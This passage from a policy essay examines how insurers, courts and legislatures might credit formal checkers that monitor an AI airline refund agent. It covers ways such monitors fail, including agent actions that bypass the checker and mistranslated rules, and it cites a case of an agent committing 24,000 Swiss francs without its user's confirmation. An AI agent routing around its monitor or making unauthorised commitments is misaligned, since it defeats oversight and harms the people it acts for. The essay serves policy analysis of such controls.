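| Refunds sent to strangers | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
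| Wrong answers about fares | 25% | $2 million | $500,000 |
| A leak of passenger records | 1% | $30 million | $300,000 |
| Total | | | $1,000,000 |

The insurer adds $400,000, bringing the premium to $1.4 million. A formal checker that eliminated refund claims would reduce the premium to $1.2 million, a saving of 14%. The added $400,000 might hardly change, because much of it pays for the capital the insurer needs to survive a $30 million leak, and the checker does nothing to prevent leaks.

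The insurer may also doubt that the guarantee's conditions hold at this airline. If it sees a one-in-five chance that actions can bypass the checker and leave half the refund risk in place, the expected saving falls to $180,000 and the premium is $1.22 million. A checker that costs $250,000 a year to run would not pay for itself through the discount alone.

An insurer could instead cover only what the supplier has proved, paying out if a forbidden refund got through the monitor. That insurance should be cheap, but it would cover very few of the losses in the table.

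### No loss history

Insurers usually learn what a precaution is worth by comparing claims from companies with and without it. In the example, thirty airlines without the checker would expect a total of three refund claims a year. If thirty airlines installed it and made no claims in a year, the insurer would have fairly good evidence that it worked, since a useless checker would produce that result only about 4% of the time. For a control against the rarer data leak, the insurer would need about 300 airlines to learn as much. By the time it had the data, many of the airlines would have changed their models and rules.

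Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks people make too much of missing loss data, because every new risk lacks it and insurers can test AI systems cheaply. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated that a serious nuclear incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. Trout says this was roughly right, while the government's latest estimate was once in every 20,000. An insurer could test a formal checker by running an airline's past requests through it, as an expert witness might, but would still have to estimate what passengers will claim.

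### When many companies share a model or a monitor

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from the many companies without losses can cover the few that have them. Suppose an insurer covers 100 airlines, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and has less than a 0.5% chance of paying $50 million or more. Now suppose instead that all 100 use a monitor with the same hidden fault, which has a 1% chance of causing the loss at every airline at once. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

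The same problem arises when companies depend on one AI model. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, point out that if a single model fails, many applications could be affected. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one company but cannot easily price a failure that spreads from an AI provider. Hurricanes also cause many losses at once, but insurers can pass part of that risk to reinsurers more easily because hurricanes have an outside trigger and a measurable strength.

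A formal checker can reduce the risk that one model's failure causes losses at many companies, at least for the actions it covers, but it can also add to that risk. If a model update made agents at every airline start paying refunds to strangers, the airlines with working checkers would still block the payments. But if the airlines all bought the same checker, or copied the same faulty rule, they would share a new weakness. An insurer covering many of them has more reason than a single airline to want proof that the checker's own code is correct. It also has reason to find out which airlines use which checker, much as AIUC recommends counting the institutions that share a model, platform or data source.

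Insurers may refuse to cover the largest shared losses at any price. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal backstop, modelled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents, for shared losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

### The danger of declaring that all actions are verified

An airline that overstates to its insurer what its checker does can lose its coverage. The clearest warning is *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), a dispute over multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in at least two ways to log in.

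International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. According to JD Supra's description of Travelers' complaint, the chief executive had to sign an "attestation" about the company's use of multi-factor authentication (MFA). Travelers issued the insurance, with a $1 million limit, in April 2022, and attackers hit ICS with ransomware in May. Browne Jacobson reports that Travelers then found ICS had used MFA only to protect its firewall, not its server or other systems.

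Travelers refused the claim and sued in July, saying it would never have issued the insurance had it known. In August the companies agreed that the court should rescind the insurance. The agreement made it "null and void, from its inception", and left ICS without cover for any past, present or future claim, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Because ICS agreed, no judge decided whether the statement was false or how much it mattered.

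ICS apparently had MFA, but not everywhere it had said it did. An airline could easily make the same mistake with a checker. For example, it might declare that "all actions are verified" when its agent can also email the accounts department, which pays refunds on request. The statement would be false even if the checker had never made an error. In many US states, an insurer can cancel cover from the start over a false statement that affected its decision, even if the company believed the statement. The airline could then lose its cover even for a leak of passenger records that had nothing to do with refunds.

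English law treats an honest mistake less harshly. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if a company was neither dishonest nor reckless and the insurer would only have charged a higher premium, the insurer can reduce its payment in proportion to the premium shortfall. An airline that paid a premium of $1.22 million when it should have paid $1.4 million would recover about 87% of its claim. If the insurer would have refused the risk, as Travelers said it would have, it can still pay nothing, but it must return the premium.

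A safer declaration would state the guarantee's limits, as a supplier's advertising should. For example, the airline could say that the checker examines every refund the agent requests through the booking system, and that staff can also pay refunds by hand. It should tell its insurer about a new voucher tool if the contract requires it to report such changes. Such a declaration may earn the airline a smaller discount, but it will make the cover much harder for the insurer to cancel.

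### Can insurers act as regulators?

Besides adjusting an airline's premium to reflect its checker, insurers could require one, inspect it, and withdraw cover if the airline stopped maintaining it. People disagree about whether insurers would do this well, and both sides rely heavily on the record of cyber insurance.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers largely failed to make their customers safer. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had configured its controls. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security seldom paid less. They also lacked good evidence about which controls worked, partly because lawyers hired after an attack sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place. A surge in ransomware in 2019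 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

Trout, who now works at AIUC but completed the research before joining, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses and have agreed to require certain controls, including MFA. Tech Policy Press also credits nervous insurers with helping to make MFA standard. Trout adds that even crude pricing discourages risk, because a company that does more of a risky activity pays more. An airline would pay more under such pricing if its agent handled twice as many conversations, but it would not pay less for adding a checker.

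The ICS dispute supports both accounts. Travelers made MFA a condition of cover, which gives companies a strong reason to adopt it. But Travelers relied on a signed form and discovered only after the attack that the protection was incomplete. The spread of MFA is also imperfect evidence of insurers' influence, since software companies and government agencies were promoting it at the same time.

Trout's older examples raise a similar difficulty. Workplace injury rates in the United States fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after laws had made employers clearly liable and insurers had sent inspectors into factories. But machinery and working practices also improved in that period, so insurers were responsible for only part of the decline. Trout and the sceptics agree that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to limit evidence than to prevent harm. For example, an insurer could tell an airline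 to keep a less detailed log.

Formal checkers are easier to inspect than many of the controls that cyber insurers failed to assess. An insurer could require the airline to compare daily the number of refunds its booking and accounts systems paid at the agent's request with the number its monitor approved. If the systems paid 1,040 refunds and the monitor approved 1,000, at least 40 were paid without the monitor's approval. The comparison would reveal this incomplete mediation without the insurer having to read any Datalog. Insurers would also have to resist pressure from brokers and customers to keep assessments light, which Schwarcz and Wolff identify as a persistent problem in cyber insurance.

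## How much legal weight should formal enforcement get?

An insurer can set different terms for each airline, but a court or legislature needs one rule for all of them. The best rule for now is to treat the use of a formal checker as evidence of care and let the court decide how much weight to give it. A presumption of care is also defensible, but only for harms that the checker's rules cover and if the airline proves that it maintained the conditions the checker's guarantee depends on.

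### Four rules applied to four failures

Four of the legal effects described at the start could be the general rule for a checker with a guarantee like FORGE's. The checker could carry no legal weight, count as evidence of care, create a presumption of care limited to harms that the proved rules cover, or give a full safe harbour to any airline with a verified checker.

Suppose the airline's written policy is to pay refunds only to the passenger's own account. In each case below, a passenger loses $300 and the airline owes her a duty of care, so the only dispute is whether it was careful enough.

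- False data: the company that supplies the airline's payment records has listed a stranger's account as the passenger's. The checker applies its rule correctly and lets the refund go to the stranger.
- Harm outside the rules: the agent wrongly tells the passenger that she can claim a refund after her trip.
- Mistranslation: somebody formalised "the passenger's own account" as "an account in the passenger's surname", and the agent pays a stranger called Smith instead of the passenger called Smith.
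- No checker: the agent pays a stranger, and a cheap comparison of account names would have stopped it.

| Case | No weight | Evidence | Limited presumption | Full safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data | The checker doesn't help the airline | The court asks whether the airline should have caught the error | The passenger must prove the airline was careless with the data | The airline wins |
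| Harm outside the rules | The checker doesn't help the airline | The checker is irrelevant | No presumption | The airline wins |
| Mistranslation | The checker doesn't help the airline | The court asks how the airline tested the translation | Depends on what "cover" means | The airline wins |
| No checker | Its absence doesn't count against the airline | Its absence counts against the airline | No presumption, and its absence counts against the airline | No protection, and its absence counts against the airline |

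The full safe harbour gives the worst results. It would protect the airline when the agent misinforms a passenger, even though the checker could not have prevented the error. It would also protect an airline that had ignored months of complaints about its payment records.

Courts would also be wrong to disregard formal checkers. If they did, a careful airline would get no credit for a precaution that stops most wrongful refunds, and a passenger could not argue that an airline was careless for refusing to buy a cheap one. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand did count the lack of radios against the owner of two tugs.

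The evidence rule leads to a sensible result in all four cases, but an airline cannot know in advance how much weight a court will give its checker.

The limited presumption has a less obvious problem. If the agent makes a payment that the airline's policy forbids, the cause must be a route around the checker, false facts, a bad translation or a defect in the checker, as explained earlier. The proof is not evidence that the airline took care over any of these, except perhaps the checker's own code. A presumption based only on the proof would protect the airline against claims about things nobody had proved. The presumption makes sense only if it rests on evidence of how the airline handled the translation, the data and the other routes to a payment.

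The mistranslation case also shows that "cover" is ambiguous. The written rule covers the payment to the other Smith, but the formal rule does not. If courts went by the formal rule, the airline would lose the presumption after every translation error, however hard it had tried to prevent errors. If courts went by the written rule, the airline would keep the presumption even if nobody had tested the translation. Courts would do better to go by the written rule and require the airline to prove that it tested the translation.

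### What Connecticut, Ohio and California have tried

Legislators have already drafted versions of the last three rules, though for independent verification of AI in general rather than for formal checkers. The main advocate is Fathom, a US organisation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private organisations check whether AI systems meet them. Verification would be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, with "legal clarity" as one of the rewards for taking part. Fathom backed California's bill, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists it as a witness in favour of Ohio's.

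Connecticut has enacted a form of the evidence rule. *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) lets a company tell a court that an approved organisation verified its AI model, but only if a private claimant sues over personal injury or property damage and the verification covered that kind of harm. The company cannot use the verification when the state brings the case, or if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. According to the General Assembly's official analysis (2026), a second bill replaces this section with similar terms from October 2027, for a pilot with up to five verifiers.

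The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a bill from December 2025, would create a presumption against liability if the injury arose from a risk that a licensed organisation had verified. To rebut it, the claimant would need "clear and convincing" evidence, more than civil courts usually require. She would have to show that the company caused her injury through conduct the bill lists, such as reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, breaking a condition of the verification or failing to disclose a newly identified risk.

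Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. Suppose a licensed organisation had verified the medication agent in the earlier overdose example. If the hospital's mistake with the scale did not break a promise to the verifier or a condition of the verification, the patient would probably lose a claim against the hospital, even with overwhelming proof of negligence. So the Ohio presumption is closer to a safe harbour than the word "rebuttable" suggests.

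Neither state's rule would apply to the airline's four cases, because both are limited to personal injury and property damage. Connecticut's rule is also about verifying AI models, so it may not cover a checker that an airline or hospital adds outside the model. Ohio's bill is more likely to cover one, because it includes applications built on models.

California's SB 813 began as a safe harbour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version as providing "civil immunity" for harm caused by certified AI, while the law firm Pillsbury calls the protection an affirmative defence against certain claims. Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined version would change the type of protection. The state Senate passed a revised bill 31 to 7 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*.

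The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license verifiers to assess catastrophic risks at the largest AI developers, so it would not cover an airline's refund agent.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford proposes a definition of reasonable care that courts could use without licensing verifiers. An agent would meet the standard if its design included four things.

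- Before any high-risk action, such as a large payment or one that cannot be undone, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets a person's confirmation.
- When somebody may rely on the agent's advice, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it checks that it is still doing what the user asked.
- The developer or deployer keeps logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

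Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. A formal checker attached to a payment tool could enforce a rule against unconfirmed payments, but it would have had nothing to block here, because the agent made the commitment while negotiating with a businessman. To catch the promise, the checker would have had to inspect outgoing messages, probably with the help of a model.

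The standard therefore covers misleading advice, which most formal checkers miss, but it does not require anyone to prove that the confirmation step works every time. An airline that used a formal checker to enforce that step would have stronger evidence than the standard requires.

Yao argues that judges could apply the standard without expertise in machine learning, because they would only need to check whether the features exist. But a feature can exist and do little good, and Yao acknowledges that users may get used to clicking through confirmations. Yao also acknowledges that the framework has not yet been tested against court decisions.

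Yao's proposal on logs is more persuasive. If a company's logs are missing or selective, the court could draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof to the company. This would help a passenger who cannot show what happened because the airline kept no record.

### The case for credit

The argument for giving checkers a fixed legal effect has four premises: checkers work, courts can examine them after an accident, credit encourages companies to adopt them, and courts cannot assess AI models directly.

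The tests described earlier are good evidence that checkers prevent the actions their rules forbid. It is less clear how much harm to customers this prevents, since fewer than a third of the actions FORGE blocked in its airline tests were ones a passenger might have complained about. The premise therefore supports giving legal credit to particular rules with a record of preventing harm, but not to checkers in general.

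The second premise is also partly right, because an expert can replay the logged facts through the rules. But the expert cannot tell from the replay whether those facts were true, and a payment that bypassed the checker may not appear in the log. The airline also controls the log and has the most to lose if it is accurate.

Businesses say they want legal credit. The Connecticut business association CBIA complained that the state's pilot is not "a true legal safe harbor" and said verification must offer "real value" to companies that take part (*Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, 2026). In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest that caps on liability could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous standards, as they think the US scheme for nuclear accidents does. But CBIA speaks for companies that would benefit, and neither source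 measures how many companies would adopt a precaution because of legal credit.

Credit may provide very little incentive. In the earlier hypothetical, the checker costs $450,000 a year, but credit could save the airline at most $150,000, the compensation for the 500 wrongful refunds that the checker misses. The table assumes that an airline without a checker pays everyone who claims.

| Passengers who claim | Cost without a checker | Cost with a checker but no credit | Cost with a checker and full credit |
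|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | $450,000 |
| 40% | $480,000 | $510,000 | $450,000 |
| 10% | $120,000 | $465,000 | $450,000 |

If every passenger claims, the airline saves money by installing the checker even without legal credit for it. If one in ten claims, the checker costs more than it saves even with full credit. Credit changes the airline's decision only if between about 38% and 43% of passengers claim. It could matter more for rare, very large claims, or if it spared companies the cost of a trial. But a more effective checker prevents more harm, which leaves less liability for credit to reduce.

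Supporters' main argument is about the limits of courts. Fathom argues that reasonable care is defined only after somebody has been hurt, by judges and juries without technical expertise. By then, AI may have changed so much that companies can learn little from the verdict about what to do next. In the first part of Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Dean Ball, a Fathom fellow, similarly questions why juries find dangers in products that expert regulators have judged safe. He cites the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, which have cost its makers more than $10 billion.

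A jury would struggle to decide whether a developer trained a model carefully. But juries already judge complicated products with the help of experts, as in *Bookout v. Toyota*, and most failures of a checker are easier to understand than a fault in a car's throttle software. For example, jurors can understand a mix-up between two people named Smith without knowing how a language model works.

Ball's comparison also depends on an expert body having examined the whole product, and a proof about a checker can't replace that examination. If the model's false statement caused the harm, the court's difficulty in assessing the model doesn't justify accepting evidence about the checker instead. Fathom itself accepts that claimants need a chance to have their cases heard in court.

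### The case against credit

Critics can object that victims would bear the remaining losses. Under a full safe harbour, the 500 passengers in the example would get nothing. Negligence law already leaves people uncompensated when the defendant was careful, so this objection is partly a reason to prefer strict liability to negligence. It counts specifically against giving credit for formal enforcement only if that credit also protects careless companies, as Ohio's bill would. A presumption that claimants could rebut by proving ordinary carelessness would protect careless companies much less often.

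Safe harbours could also weaken insurance. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on a state policy report, LawAI argues that insurance will no longer accurately reflect the risk if companies are not liable for the harm they cause. An insurer that never pays for refunds sent to strangers has no reason to check whether the agent can email the accounts department. The evidence rule avoids most of this problem because the insurer may still have to pay.

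Companies might also choose narrow rules that are easy to prove. For example, an airline could prove that no refund exceeds the fare, which protects only the airline. Limiting credit to harms the rules cover would make that proof useless against a passenger's claim. But credit could still lead companies to spend money on proofs instead of better precautions, such as the daily comparison of names.

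Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, similarly objects to making frontier developers' liability depend on specified precautions, because developers would then have less reason to look for others. Weil would hold them strictly liable instead. The objection is strong against safe harbours and presumptions but weaker against the evidence rule, which lets a court give any precaution the weight it deserves.

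Legal standards can also become fixed, and Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warns lawmakers against deciding too early what the standards should be and who should certify companies. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance had hidden habitual "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. An airline could do the same if it renewed its proof every year without checking whether the agent had new tools.

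Ohio's bill would partly address the problem of outdated verification methods. Verifiers could update their methods as soon as they notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object. The attorney general would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete, but this would work only if the attorney general's office noticed in time.

The bill would also require revocation, after an optional chance to fix the problem, if a verified system caused material harm of the kind the verifier was meant to prevent. That is too strict, because even a good verifier will sometimes approve a system that later fails. Verifiers might then avoid the risks that most need checking. Connecticut's act more sensibly allows revocation on this ground only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's work.

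Finally, suppliers could shape the standards to suit their products. In Connecticut and Ohio, would-be verifiers propose their own definitions of acceptable risk, which the state then approves or rejects. A company that sells Datalog checkers would prefer a definition that counts only formally proved rules, even though its rivals' products might prevent as much harm.

Independence rules help with this, and Ohio would license only verifiers that had shown they were independent of the AI industry. Defining acceptable risk by results would help more. For example, a limit of fewer than one wrongful refund in 10,000 conversations would let companies choose their own methods instead of requiring them to write refund rules in Datalog. Fathom also prefers standards based on outcomes.

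### Five conditions for a presumption

These arguments favour the evidence rule, which needs no new law and avoids most of the objections. A legislature that wants to give companies more certainty could add a limited presumption, but its conditions should address the ways a checker can fail.

The airline should generally have to prove it met the conditions, because it is asking for the benefit and holds most of the evidence. A passenger has no practical way to find out whether the accounts department pays refunds on request.

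| Condition | Who should prove it | What would be good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the harm that occurred | The airline | The written and formal rules in force that day, compared with what the agent did |
| Somebody validated the translation | The airline, with help from whoever wrote the formal rules | Results on past requests that staff had already decided, and a review by someone who knows the law |
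| Somebody tested complete mediation | The airline | A list of every way the agent can cause a payment, and regular comparisons of payments with the checker's approvals |
| The supplier disclosed the guarantee's assumptions, and the airline monitored them | The supplier for disclosure, the airline for monitoring | The supplier's documents, and the airline's records of data errors and what it did about them |
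| Someone independent checked all of this | The airline | The full report, including any failures, and proof of who paid for it |

To qualify, the airline should have to prove that it took the steps in the table before the accident and repeated them when the system changed. Requiring proof that each safeguard worked perfectly would disqualify the airline after any accident.

The mistranslated surname shows why validation needs both a test and an independent reviewer. If only one refund request in 50,000 would send money to a stranger with the passenger's surname, a test on 2,000 past requests would have about a 4% chance of including such a case. An independent reviewer reading the rule would probably spot the mistake within a minute. The airline should not get the presumption if it ran the test but nobody outside the company read the rule.

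If the data were false, the airline would qualify for the presumption only if it had checked the supplier's records, for instance by comparing a sample with what passengers had entered. The supplier's good reputation should not be enough. If the airline did check, and a reasonable sample would have missed the error, the presumption would give it useful protection.

Once the airline has proved the conditions, the passenger should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that some carelessness by the airline more likely than not caused her loss. That could include a failure to take a precaution unrelated to the checker. She should also get the logs and the rules before she has to prove anything. If the airline failed to keep them, it should lose the presumption.

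A presumption with these conditions would be modest, because it would mainly stop the passenger from relying on the accident alone. It may be worth having for a hospital whose medication agent could injure many patients, since one independent review could support the hospital's defence in every case. For a small hotel that uses a checker to stop its agent from refunding the wrong guest, the review could easily cost more than all the refunds at stake. The hotel would do better to keep good records and offer them to the court as ordinary evidence of care.
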